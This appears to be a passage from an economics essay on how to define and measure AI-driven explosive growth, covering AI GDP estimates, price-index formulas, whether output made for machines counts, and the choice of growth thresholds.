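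Trammell thinks the ordinary argument for explosive growth, in which robots build more robots, is powerful, and he expects full automation to happen eventually. But he gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, will permanently hold GDP growth below ten times today's rate. Even without such a bottleneck, he gives a one in four chance that growth never exceeds that level. The total chance that it never does is therefore about one half (1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3), which puts his median forecast for peak GDP growth almost exactly at the usual threshold for explosive growth, with a huge range on both sides. These numbers are tentative and rest more on judgement than on any model.

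Returning to base-year prices would not help. Trammell gives the example of a world in which the oceans turn into orange juice. Measured at the old price of orange juice, that economy would have grown explosively, even though people would have gained only free orange juice.

### Measuring the output of AI

AI output is already soaring while its prices collapse. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate how much AI the United States produced from 2023 to 2025. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

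They use projections of data centres' power consumption and the characteristics of each type of chip to estimate how many hours the chips ran. They then multiply the hours by the lowest contract rental rate available for each type, which gives $37 billion of computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing capacity roughly tripled each year.

The next step is to divide the computing equally between running models for users (inference) and developing new ones. The equal split is an assumption based on anecdotal accounts, because companies don't publish the actual figures.

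The adjustment for quality matters most. For inference, the price measure is the lowest price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, for a fixed amount of text from a model at a given level of benchmark performance. That price fell by about 97 percent a year. Models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the adjusted fall is 94 percent, and a dollar buys about sixteen times as much after a year. Spending rose about 2.4-fold, so inference output grew roughly 39-fold a year. For development, the adjustment relies on an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Real development output grew almost ninefold.

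Taking the arithmetic average of the two components' growth rates, weighted by spending, gives growth in AI production of 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025. A Fisher index of the same components, linked once a year, would give roughly 1,750 percent, so even within the AI sector the choice of formula changes measured growth by more than 500 percentage points.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate what they call AI GDP by treating the AI sector as an island that trades with the rest of the economy. They start with the sector's production, add a margin for the companies that sell AI services, and subtract the electricity and human labour that the island imports. AI GDP was $251 billion in 2025, about the revenue of American passenger airlines. It grew by about 145 percent a year in dollars, but in real terms, on a chained Fisher index, it grew by 2,600 percent in 2024 and 2,658 percent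 in 2025, or about 27-fold each year.

Those figures cover only the United States, and several inputs are guesses. The calculation assumes that the margin is half the cost of inference computing, that the labour cost of AI services is a tenth of that computing cost, and that each chip's rental price stays constant over time. A separate count based on worldwide chip sales shows spending growing even faster, by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025. Halving the quality adjustment would still leave growth above 1,000 percent, so the broad finding would hold even with considerable error. The level of real AI GDP is harder to interpret. It is $31 trillion for 2025 in 2023 dollars, about as large as the whole American economy, because it is the 2023 figure multiplied by two years of real growth, during which the price of AI output fell by more than 99 percent. As with Whelan's computers,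 it can't be added to or subtracted from the rest of GDP.

### How much the formula matters

The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate of what AI did to GDP. AI GDP of $251 billion is about 0.8 percent of American GDP. The calculation assumes that all of it was final spending, that its real output grew 27-fold in a year, and that nothing else in the economy changed. In fact, businesses use up much of it in making other things. The second column keeps AI at 0.8 percent of spending in both years. The third lets its share rise from 0.35 to 0.8 percent, roughly as AI GDP did between 2024 and 2025. The last column shows the constant share AI would need to push GDP growth to 30 percent by itself.

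| Formula, linked once a year | Growth added, constant share | Growth added, rising share | Share needed for 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year's prices (Laspeyres) | 20.8 points | 9.1 points | 1.2 percent |
| Second year's prices (Paasche) | 0.8 points | 0.8 points | 24 percent |
| Fisher | 10.3 points | 4.9 points | 2.5 percent |
| Törnqvist | 2.7 points | 1.9 points | 8 percent |

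The arithmetic for the second column is short:

- Laspeyres: 0.008 × 26 = 0.208, because 27-fold growth is an increase of 26 times the original amount.
- Paasche: 1 / (0.992 + 0.008/27) = 1.0078.
- Fisher: √(1.208 × 1.0078) = 1.103.
- Törnqvist: e^(0.008 × ln 27) = 1.027.

Depending on the formula, the same sector adds about 21 points to growth, or 10, or 3, or less than 1. Fisher and Törnqvist indexes normally agree almost exactly, and economists treat the choice between them as a technicality. They differ here because the quantity changes 27-fold within one link of the chain. Shorter links remove most of the disagreement. If growth is smooth over the year and the share is constant, the sector adds 3.0 points under a Fisher index linked quarterly and 2.7 under one linked monthly. A definition of explosive growth that relies on chain-weighted GDP should therefore specify how often to link.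 Few people do this because it makes almost no difference at ordinary growth rates.

Korinek and McKelvey give their own upper bound by assuming that all the quality gains passed straight into final output. Real US growth would then have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, which still leaves it far below 30 percent. An annual Fisher index with a rising share gives similar figures (2.1 and 4.9 points).

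### Whether buyers value the gains

The 27-fold figure is itself open to doubt. Statistical agencies already adjust for quality with hedonic price indexes, which, as BEA explains, estimate a standardised price for goods such as computers whose characteristics change quickly. Adjusted for quality, the price of a computer in the US consumer price index fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, but few people paid three-quarters less for one, because they bought better computers.

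The economics blog Conversable Economist objected in June 2026 that such adjustments describe what producers make without directly accounting for its value to buyers. Extra speed and power may be valuable up to a point and then matter much less. If so, a 2,000 percent rise in quality-adjusted AI output is not a 2,000 percent rise in value. Korinek and McKelvey largely concede this, accepting that the link between benchmark scores and usefulness is uncertain and that people often use an overpowered model for a simple task.

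The objection is closely related to the choice of formula. Valuing this year's output at last year's prices assumes that the 27th unit of AI is worth as much to people as the first was, while valuing it at this year's prices assumes that the first was worth no more than the 27th. The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes are two guesses at a value between these extremes, and nobody can say which is closer to the truth without knowing how quickly the value of extra AI falls.

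Korinek and McKelvey argue that earlier technologies, such as computer chips and the internet, needed human workers and users, which limited how much their falling prices could matter. If AI replaced workers across most of the economy, buyers would compare its price with a wage instead of with the price of last year's model. AI's price might then fall more slowly, its share of spending could grow with its output, and growth that now barely registers in GDP could appear there quite suddenly.

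## Deciding whether output made for AI systems counts

National accounts classify each product by who buys it and for what purpose, so the same hour of computing can raise GDP by its full price or not at all. Today this classification changes measured American growth by a fraction of a percentage point. If machines built and ran most other machines, it could determine whether measured growth in a given year was 45 percent or 3 percent.

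### How national accounts treat AI now

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces how AI spending reaches American GDP. The table adapts the paper's examples and adds the free chatbot.

| Transaction | Entry in the accounts | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A person buys a ChatGPT subscription | Household consumption | Full price |
| OpenAI trains a new model on Amazon's cloud | Investment in research and development | Full price |
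| The Defense Department runs its models on Microsoft's cloud | Government consumption | Full price |
| A foreign firm rents computing in Google's American data centres | Exports | Full price |
| A cloud company buys servers | Investment | Price minus the imported part |
| A company buys ChatGPT for its staff | Intermediate input | None |
| A person uses a free chatbot | No household purchase | None |

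Suppose a carmaker sells $100 million of cars and replaces $10 million of wages with $6 million of AI services. Households still buy $100 million of cars, so GDP is the same, but $6 million of it now comes from the AI company instead of the carmaker. GDP rises only if the carmaker makes more or better cars, or if the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

Free services can lower GDP. If someone stops paying a lawyer $300 and asks a free chatbot instead, household consumption falls by $300 until the person spends the money on something else. Coyle and Poquiz expect this to happen with legal services and medical triage, and warn that the national accounts could show a decline even as people became better off. Korinek and McKelvey avoid part of the problem by estimating AI output from the computing it uses, so their figures include free use.

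Imports matter most for data centres. American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualised rate of 104 percent in the first quarter of 2025, and some commentators credited AI with most of the country's growth. But American firms buy many of their servers from abroad, and imports of computers and peripherals rose by 236 percent in the same quarter. GDP excludes imports, and subtracting these cut the contribution of technology investment to GDP growth from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3.

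| 2025, annualised | GDP growth | Technology investment, net of imports | Household consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −0.6 percent | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Second quarter | 3.8 percent | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Third quarter | 4.3 percent | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |

The middle column covers all information technology, because the accounts do not separate AI from the rest. Imports and exports cancel in world output, so an imported server counts at its full price.

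Sales of AI services could soon add as much to GDP as building data centres does. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building and cooling, and that cloud companies quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one. If data centres stay full, a year's sales would be of the same order as the investment. The quoted rents are list prices, and large customers negotiate their own.

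The estimate also assumes that a large share of the services goes to final users. Korinek and McKelvey take the opposite view, that most AI production is intermediate, and nobody has the data to settle it. The Italian economists made their assumption because, they say, few firms outside the AI industry had adopted AI by 2025. If they are right, the intermediate share should rise as adoption spreads, and AI could become more important to the economy while a smaller share of its sales counts directly toward GDP.

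### When machines build machines

In the national accounts, AI is something that businesses own. The 2025 revision of the international rules lists it as a type of software. The rules do not cover an AI system that buys things for itself.

Whether output made for AI systems counts would matter in an economy like the one *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes. In that economy, machines extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, build factories and power plants, and make the chips for training the AI that controls the robots. Until now, people have had to work alongside machines, so adding more machines has eventually led to a shortage of workers, but this economy would not have that limit.

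Under today's rules, GDP would include nearly all output made for AI systems. Robots, factories and power plants last for years, so they count as investment. The electricity and AI services used to make a robot are intermediate inputs, but the price of the finished robot includes their cost, just as the price of bread includes the cost of the wheat.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "breakaway" for the point at which such a sector can pay for itself. Before breakaway, workers' savings fund some of the new machines, even as the machines replace workers. After it, income from machines and other capital is enough to fund all the new machines. An economy could be highly automated and still not have reached breakaway.

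In a simple example, an economy produces 100 a year. People consume 95, and the other 5 is the output of a machine sector in which each machine builds one copy of itself a year. The machines don't wear out, and people receive nothing from the sector. Human consumption grows by 3 percent a year, and prices stay the same.

| Year | Human consumption | Machine sector | Total output | Growth in total output |
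|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 5 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 97.9 | 10 | 107.9 | 7.9 percent |
| 2 | 100.8 | 20 | 120.8 | 12.0 percent |
| 3 | 103.8 | 40 | 143.8 | 19.1 percent |
| 4 | 106.9 | 80 | 186.9 | 29.98 percent |
| 5 | 110.1 | 160 | 270.1 | 44.5 percent |
| 10 | 127.7 | 5,120 | 5,247.7 | 95.5 percent |

Growth passes 30 percent in year 5. By then human consumption is 16 percent higher than at the start, the same increase that five years of ordinary growth would have produced. By year 10 the economy is 52 times its original size, while human consumption is 34 percent higher than at the start.

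This result depends largely on assuming constant prices. If the price of machines halved each year as their number doubled, spending on them would stay at 5 while human consumption grew, and chain-weighted growth would fall from 6.7 percent in year 1 to 5.8 percent in year 10.

Whether an economy has grown explosively can depend on how one counts output made for AI systems. One can count it as investment, exclude it unless it eventually leads to consumption by people, or treat the AI systems as consumers.

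### Counting it all as investment

Statisticians have always counted investment regardless of whom it will eventually serve, so a steel mill counts whether its steel goes into prams or into more steel mills. The best justification is that people could have consumed more instead of investing. Trammell defines real GDP as what real consumption would be if people saved nothing, which makes the saving rate the fraction of possible consumption that they give up. On this view, the owners of the machine sector in year 5 could have consumed another 160 but chose to build machines.

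That holds if the machines can make things people want. General-purpose robots could switch from building robots to building houses, but a chain of specialised chip factories could not make such a switch, at least not quickly. In that case, most of the 160 was never available to anyone.

Most writers on explosive growth define their threshold in terms of GWP, so they count investment in full without discussing it. The theory they rely on is also about output. Suppose K robots each produce A robots' worth of goods a year, so total output is A × K. If the owners put a fraction s of output into new robots and a fraction d of the robots wears out each year, both the number of robots and output grow at a rate of sA − d. In the example, A and s are 1 and d is 0, so the sector doubles every year. Consumption affects growth only through s, and the less people consume, the faster the economy grows.

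Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower workers' share of income, while wages might rise or fall. A forecast of explosive growth based on their models is therefore compatible with falling pay for most people.

Counting all investment is also practical because agencies already collect the figures. And a machine sector that doubled every year would transform the world whether or not anyone consumed its output, just as output used for weapons or research can.

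### Counting only what people eventually consume

The argument for leaving out machine output is that production matters because of what people get from it. If a machine sector grew forever but delivered nothing to people, they would be exactly as well off as if it didn't exist.

Several recent papers account separately for output that goes to AI systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides output into human consumption, reinvestment and a "leak", which AI agents absorb in activity that nobody has verified to be useful. If the leak grows faster than productivity, GDP grows rapidly while the part left for people shrinks. The paper's examples are less convincing than the division itself. They include agents that trade at high frequency, generate code and file enormous numbers of automated lawsuits. When one business buys such services from another, they are intermediate and do not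 raise GDP by themselves, although investment in more agents would.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) defines "Ghost GDP" as the growth of real output minus the growth of income weighted by how much of it people spend. It is positive when the gains go to capital, whose owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. If spendable income in the example grew as fast as human consumption, Ghost GDP would be 41.5 points in year 5 (44.5 − 3). Citrini, an investment research firm, popularized the term in early 2026 with a scenario of mass job losses. Fortune (2026) objected that the scenario assumes the lost wages vanish from the economy permanently. This is a fair criticism of the forecast but not of the definition, because Ghost GDP would be small if the wages came back in another form.

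The word "eventually" is the harder problem. Suppose people take half of the machine sector's output every year, and the machines can make consumer goods as easily as they make machines. The sector then grows by 50 percent a year instead of 100 percent. Total output growth passes 30 percent in year 10, and human consumption growth passes it in year 12. So the consumption rule agrees with the investment rule after a two-year delay if people take half of the output, and never agrees with it if they take none. In year 5 of the original example, nobody could know whether people would eventually consume the output, because the owners might be planning to reinvest for another decade and then consume on an enormous scale.

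*On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (Weitzman 1974) interprets net output, which is consumption plus the value of net investment, as the constant level of consumption that people would value as highly as the path they actually expect. Investment is included because it represents future growth in consumption. Someone who cares only about what people consume can therefore accept GDP-like figures, with depreciation subtracted.

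But the argument holds only if a machine's price reflects what people will get from it. Human investors pay for a machine because they expect to spend the income one day, or to sell the machine to someone who does. If the machines in the example never produce anything for people, human consumption is the same with or without them, and by Weitzman's reasoning the investment is worth nothing. The accounts could still record a positive price if the buyers were AI systems, or companies that reinvested everything indefinitely. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey chapter, discusses a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either consumption goods for people or copies of itself, and some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should. The chapter explains that when nobody can reliably tell mutants from normal machines, market prices no longer direct resources to the right uses.

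Weitzman's result also fails under conditions that explosive growth would bring. Brekke (1991), in *Net National Product as a Welfare Indicator*, showed that it does not hold when technology improves, or when an extra unit of consumption is worth less to people the more they already have.

Human consumption is also an imperfect measure of benefit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that AI systems could increase how much people buy by manipulating their desires. It proposes keeping GDP as a measure of production and publishing separate accounts for other things that matter. This approach makes sense for explosive growth. Total output shows whether growth is explosive as it happens, and human consumption, reported next to it, shows whether people have shared in that growth.

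### Counting AI systems as consumers

Statisticians treat workers as consumers and computer chips as equipment. If a hairdresser sells $100 worth of haircuts and spends $20 of her income on food, they count both, for a total of $120. If a data centre sells $100 worth of computing to households and uses $20 worth of electricity, they count only $100 because the electricity is an input, even though it keeps the chips working much as food keeps the hairdresser working.

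Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, argued that economists could describe both in the same way. Standard economics treats people as agents who consume and supply labour, and machines as objects that receive investment and supply capital services. In his framework, people and machines are two kinds of entity. Each absorbs resources to maintain itself, improve itself or multiply, and each supplies something to production. Output is split between them:

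Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y = F(AʰLʰ, AᵐLᵐ, T)

Here Xʰ and Xᵐ are what people and machines absorb, and Y is total output. Lʰ and Lᵐ are the work they supply, Aʰ and Aᵐ are how productive that work is, and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. The equation does not require people to be present, and Korinek concluded that an economy run by machines for machines is possible. He meant this as a warning, because people and machines would compete for T, and he suggested setting aside incomes or restricted property rights for people.

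Under this rule, the whole machine column counts, as it does when treated as investment, and so does the machines' upkeep. If each machine in the example uses electricity worth a fifth of its output, growth in year 4 is 33.7 percent and the economy passes the threshold a year earlier. The effect would be tiny for now, since Korinek and McKelvey put the electricity bill of American AI at about $12 billion in 2025, or 5 percent of their AI GDP.

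The rule on whether to count output made for AI systems would also change the price index, because machines use chips and power while people buy haircuts and housing. Korinek observed that the prices of what machines use fall faster, so the same economy shows faster real growth when measured with those prices than with consumer prices.

He based the framework on the use of resources, and noted that absorbing them requires neither consciousness nor a soul. This keeps disputes about machine minds out of the accounting, but it makes the definition of consumption too broad. One of his own examples is a computer virus, which takes resources without owning anything, and few people would count the electricity it uses as consumption. Anyone who wants machine consumption to count because the machines benefit from it needs a separate argument that they can be better or worse off, since a framework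 based on resource use can't show that.

Korinek has not proposed such a change to headline GDP, and his later work with McKelvey places AI GDP alongside the official figure. A separate account of the AI sector can therefore provide most of what the rule would add, without requiring anyone to decide which machines are consumers.

### AI systems in the population

If AI systems count as consumers, it seems they should also count as part of the population, and counting them there can make explosive growth disappear. Suppose the economy in the example has 95 people and 5 machines, and the number of people never changes.

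| Year | People and machines | Output per person | Output per person or machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 135 | 1.51 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 175 | 1.97 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 255 | 2.84 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 5,215 | 55.24 | 1.01 |

In year 5, total output and output per person both rise by 44.5 percent, while output per member of the enlarged population falls by 0.8 percent. After ten years, this last measure is less than 1 percent above its starting level.

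Output from the machine sector is A × K, so output per machine is A, which is constant in the example. As machines come to make up nearly the whole population, average output settles at what one machine produces. It could then grow only if each machine became more productive. Similarly, for most of economic history, as Trammell notes, growth in world output came mainly from growth in the human population, and living standards changed little.

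Nobody has a good way to count AI systems. One could count chips, models, running copies of a model, or tasks in progress. If a company ran twice as many copies of each system at half the speed, the machine population would double and average output would nearly halve by year 10, even though total production stayed the same. Weighting each system by the number of workers it could replace avoids that problem, but a system that became ten times as productive at human jobs would then count as ten times as many workers, so average output would not reflect the improvement.

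The population in a per-person figure also has to match the output being divided. Dividing human consumption by people and machines together gives 0.95 in year 0 and 0.43 in year 5, a fall of 55 percent even though every person is consuming more. Dividing total output by people alone gives 2.84, although the average person consumes only 1.16. The 2.84 measures production per person, not who receives it.

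A threshold for total output doesn't depend on who counts as part of the population. A threshold for output per head has to define the population as human beings, as some bets on growth do. Otherwise, someone could accept every fact about the AI systems but include them in the population, and so claim that growth had been ordinary.

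## Setting the threshold

A threshold can be a fixed number, such as 30 percent a year, or a multiple of a baseline, such as ten times today's rate. These two examples match only when the baseline is 3 percent, which is roughly how fast total world output grows. Output per person at the frontier grows at about 2 percent, so a tenfold threshold would be 20 percent. Suppose world output per person rose by 25 percent in a year and population by 1 percent, so that total output rose by 26.25 percent. That growth would be explosive under the tenfold threshold for output per person but not under a 30 percent threshold for total output.

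### Fixed and relative thresholds

It is easy to switch baselines by accident. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated the economic effects of AI using Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, which is growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy took this to mean 20 percent a year, because GDP per person grew by about 2 percent a year in the twentieth century. Besiroglu then also used 20 percent, but for growth in GWP, where it is closer to seven times the usual rate.

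His later definition with Erdil has a similar mismatch. Erdil and Besiroglu describe explosive growth as ten times what is typical in frontier economies, but their figure of 30 percent applies to the whole world. Advanced economies grew by 1.8 percent in 2025, and ten times that is 18 percent. The threshold also depends on the period used. According to DBnomics' *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*, a copy of the official American series, US growth averaged 3.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2025 but was 2.1 percent in 2025, so a tenfold threshold for the United States could be 33 percent or 21 percent.

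The baseline can also change after someone makes a forecast. Suppose world growth rises gradually to 6 percent by 2050 and then jumps to 40 percent. That is far above a fixed threshold of 30 percent, but it is less than seven times the rate just before the jump, so it would not meet a tenfold threshold. If growth instead slowed to 1 percent, which Davidson's report treats as a serious possibility, ten times that rate would be only 10 percent, about as fast as China grew for four decades.

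A threshold set as a multiple of the normal growth rate is useful for describing how abrupt a change would feel. A fixed rate is better for forecasts and bets, because nobody has to agree later on what the normal rate was. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders's bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, uses a fixed 30 percent threshold and runs until 2043. A multiple has most of the same benefit if it specifies the baseline period, as in "ten times average growth in 2016–2025".

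### Why ten times

The usual reason for choosing a factor of ten is that growth has risen that much before. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the acceleration they discuss to the Industrial Revolution. In the data Davidson used, GWP growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent.

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, objected that the ratio depends on the growth rate before the Industrial Revolution, which nobody knows well. If that rate was 0.3 percent, growth has since risen tenfold. If it was 0.1 percent, growth has risen thirtyfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite, which can't mean that infinite growth is possible. The rise is about 3 percentage points in every case. Jones concluded that history shows growth can rise by 3 points, and that a rise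 of nearly 30 points has no precedent.

He had good reason to think that early growth was close to zero. He put American income per person at about 100 times the minimum people need to survive. At 1.8 percent a year, the American average since 1870, income rises a hundredfold in about 258 years. If it had always grown that fast, Americans would have been at the survival minimum in the 1760s, and anyone living earlier could not have survived.

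Davidson accepted that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could reach 3 percent. One notes that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. The other replies that this shows only that growth can rise by 0.3 percentage points, and that 3 percent growth is absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. The economist who relied on the ratio would have been right. Davidson also suggested using only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of world output. That excludes zero growth, under which output never doubles, and most very low rates, since output growing at 0.03 percent takes about 4,600 years to double twice.

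The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks 30 percent is too strange to consider, but a much weaker reason for setting the threshold at ten times rather than five or twenty. Davidson himself thinks the pre-modern data are so uncertain that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. In that case, there has been one large acceleration since the invention of farming, not a series of tenfold steps.

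The comparison also concerns the size of the change, not its speed. According to Davidson, the rise from 0.3 to 3 percent took more than 150 years. If the growth rate rose steadily, by about 1.5 percent a year, someone who lived to 70 would have seen it go from, say, 1 percent to a little under 3 percent. A tenfold rise within a decade or two would be a very different experience. The Industrial Revolution therefore supports a threshold several times higher than today's rate, but the factor of ten is mostly a convenient round number.

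### The fastest growth on record

A better reason for a threshold as high as 30 percent is that even single countries have rarely grown that fast. Some versions of this claim go too far. Several countries have grown faster than 10 percent, though the objection that Davidson set out to answer holds that none ever has.

The United States did so during the Second World War. The table uses official figures from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, in billions of 2017 dollars.

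| Year | Real GDP | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1,428 | 8.8 percent |
| 1941 | 1,681 | 17.7 percent |
| 1942 | 1,999 | 18.9 percent |
| 1943 | 2,339 | 17.0 percent |
| 1944 | 2,525 | 8.0 percent |
| 1945 | 2,500 | −1.0 percent |
| 1946 | 2,210 | −11.6 percent |

Output rose by 64 percent in three years, and growth of 18.9 percent in 1942 is the highest annual rate in the American series. GDP in 1940 was already 20 percent above its 1929 level, so this was not a recovery of output lost in the Depression. But the country still had many unemployed workers, and much of the extra output was weapons. Growth stopped when the war ended. The episode shows that a large, technically advanced economy can grow at six times its normal rate for a few years when the government directs production and there is spare labour to use.

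Peacetime growth has been slower but has lasted much longer. According to the *Growth Report*, 13 economies, including Japan, South Korea and China (Poverty News Blog 2008), have grown by an average of at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more since 1950. At 7 percent, output grows 5.4-fold in 25 years, which would take about six and a half years at 30 percent. China averaged 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018. Shorter periods of double-digit growth are fairly common. Werker (2012) found 33 episodes in national data for 1960–2010 in which a country's real GDP grew by at least 10 percent a year over eight years.

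Besiroglu cited East Asia's catch-up as a reason not to dismiss very fast growth. Clancy agreed that this precedent made another acceleration more plausible, but noted that nobody attributes those booms to a sudden influx of intelligence. Countries that are catching up can also adopt technology that others have already developed, which the world as a whole cannot do.

Small countries have sometimes grown by more than 30 percent in a year. Guyana began extracting oil at the end of 2019, and its real GDP grew by 62.3 percent in 2022, the fastest in the world (IMF 2023). Its growth averaged 47 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 (IMF 2025). In 2024 the oil sector grew by nearly 58 percent and the rest of the economy by more than 13 percent. Like Ireland in 2015, Guyana is a reason to apply the threshold to the world or to a large economy. A small country can export as much oil as it can pump without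 much effect on the world price, but the world as a whole has no one to export to.

### Benjamin Jones's objection

Jones objected to the 30 percent figure mainly because of what it implies when it compounds. He wrote that after 25 years people would be about 1,000 times richer. Since American incomes are about 100 times the survival minimum, he reasoned, those 25 years would have to deliver ten times the gains of all human history. The exact factor is about 700 (1.30^25 = 706), which would make it seven times. Jones had rounded the doubling time to 2.5 years, which allows ten doublings in 25 years (2^10 = 1,024). The difference hardly affects his argument, since output would reach 1,000 times its starting level about sixteen months later.

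He also doubted that an economy could replace its equipment that quickly. Going from horses to airplanes took generations. A comparable change every few years would make aircraft obsolete and put pilots out of work, and many people would have reason to obstruct it.

Davidson replied that much of humanity's technical progress had gone into supporting more people rather than making each person richer, so average income understates that progress. Jones accepted this. Davidson also preferred to think of ten years of growth at 30 percent, which he said would involve all the technical progress of the past century. Ten years at 30 percent multiply output by 13.8, which takes 89 years at 3 percent. Clancy had made a similar comparison: a decade at 20 percent produces as much growth as about 90 years at 2 percent.

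Davidson also replied, much as he had to Vollrath, that output can grow a great deal just by raising everyone to a standard of living that already exists. This time he chose a higher standard, that of people who consume more than $1 million a year. World output per person was about $10,000, so reaching that standard would take a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 30 percent. Jones answered that he had been imagining 30 percent growth in the United States or other advanced countries. He said catching up is a different problem, because poor countries often stay poor due to corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix these. This disagreement depended on the choice of output measure, since growth from poorer countries catching up counts toward a threshold for world output but not toward one for output per person at the frontier.

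Jones then conceded that his choice of 25 years had been arbitrary. He found 30 percent annual growth more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, while a century of it would multiply income by 250 billion. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it is assumed to last.

The objection therefore concerns how long explosive growth could last, but a single year can meet the usual definitions. Even Besiroglu's stricter definition from the debate requires only ten years. It would be a mistake to judge a forecast of one such year by whether 25 seem plausible, or the reverse.

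Ordinary growth also looks radical if it compounds for long enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which questions whether 30 percent growth could be sustained, quotes the historian Ian Morris on continued growth of 3.5 percent. At that rate, the world economy would be about 30 times as large after a century, and Morris thinks it could not get there simply by making more of what it makes now.

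### Bars of 10, 15 and 20 percent

A threshold below 30 percent can be more useful, depending on the question. The table shows how much output would grow in fifteen years at each rate, and gives examples of countries that have already grown faster.

| Bar | Size after fifteen years (start = 1) | Past growth above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4.2 | 33 episodes of eight years or more, 1960–2010 |
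| 15 percent | 8.1 | United States, 1941–43 |
| 20 percent | 15.4 | Ireland, 2015 |
| 30 percent | 51.2 | Guyana, average for 2022–24 |

A 10 percent threshold suits the question of whether AI has given a rich country, or the world, faster growth than it has ever had in normal times. It is a poor test for developing countries, since so many have passed it. It is demanding for the world, which grew only 6.5 percent even in the 2021 rebound from the pandemic. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, use this threshold. They are very optimistic about AI's abilities but think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Doubling output in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, which they consider massive. A tenfold rise takes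 16.6 percent, little more than half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

A threshold of 15 percent separates severe economic disruption from a strong boom. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the American economy up to 2030. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the "extreme" one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A 30 percent threshold would class both scenarios as not explosive, which is too coarse for planning unemployment insurance or tax policy.

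A threshold of 20 percent annual growth is ten times the growth rate of output per person at the frontier and just above the American record of 18.9 percent, set during the wartime boom. That makes it a good choice for anyone who wants a growth rate that mobilisation has never produced in a large economy. It is also the lower end of the range Ajeya Cotra used to define transformative AI.

Keeping the threshold at 30 percent makes a false alarm unlikely, because nobody could attribute GWP growth that fast to catch-up, a war economy or an oil discovery. The drawback is that most of the growth rates people now debate are below it.

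### The cliff at the bar

Any threshold separates cases that are nearly the same. Suppose growth counts as explosive if it reaches 15 percent in any single year. An economy that grows by 14 percent a year for seven years doesn't qualify, even though its output ends up 2.5 times what it was (1.14^7 = 2.50). One that grows by 15 percent for one year and by 3 percent for the next six does qualify, but it ends up only 37 percent larger. An economy that grows by 15 percent in all seven years also qualifies, and it ends up only 6 percent larger than the one that grew by 14 percent.

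Measurement error makes it harder to tell whether growth near the threshold has crossed it. *Guyana set to remain Caribbean's fastest-growing economy* (2026), from Guyana's Department of Public Information, gives the IMF's figure for the country's 2025 growth as 19.3 percent, while the World Bank puts it at 15.4 percent. Guyana would pass a 17 percent threshold by the IMF's figure but not by the World Bank's. American statistics are better, but agencies revise them too. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which sets the threshold at 15 percent, includes a special procedure for any result between 14.5 and 15.5 percent.

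Raising or lowering the threshold only moves the point at which a small difference in growth changes the result. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving separate probabilities for growth above 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent, so that a long run at 14 percent counts as a hit on the lowest threshold instead of a complete miss. Another option is to set the target as a level, such as output doubling within seven years, which takes average growth of 10.4 percent. The economy that grew by 14 percent a year would easily meet that target, while the one with a single fast year would miss it. A level target also has a cutoff, but economies just on either side of it end up almost the same size.

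## Choosing the time window and excluding rebounds

A threshold of 30 percent a year does not specify which year to use or what to compare it with. By one common measure, the United States has already passed the threshold. Its real GDP grew at an annual rate of 33.4 percent in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. BEA's *2020Q3 (Third Estimate) Comparisons* (2020) lists no earlier quarter with a rate that high, but the economy was still smaller than before the pandemic.

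### Annualised quarters and longer windows

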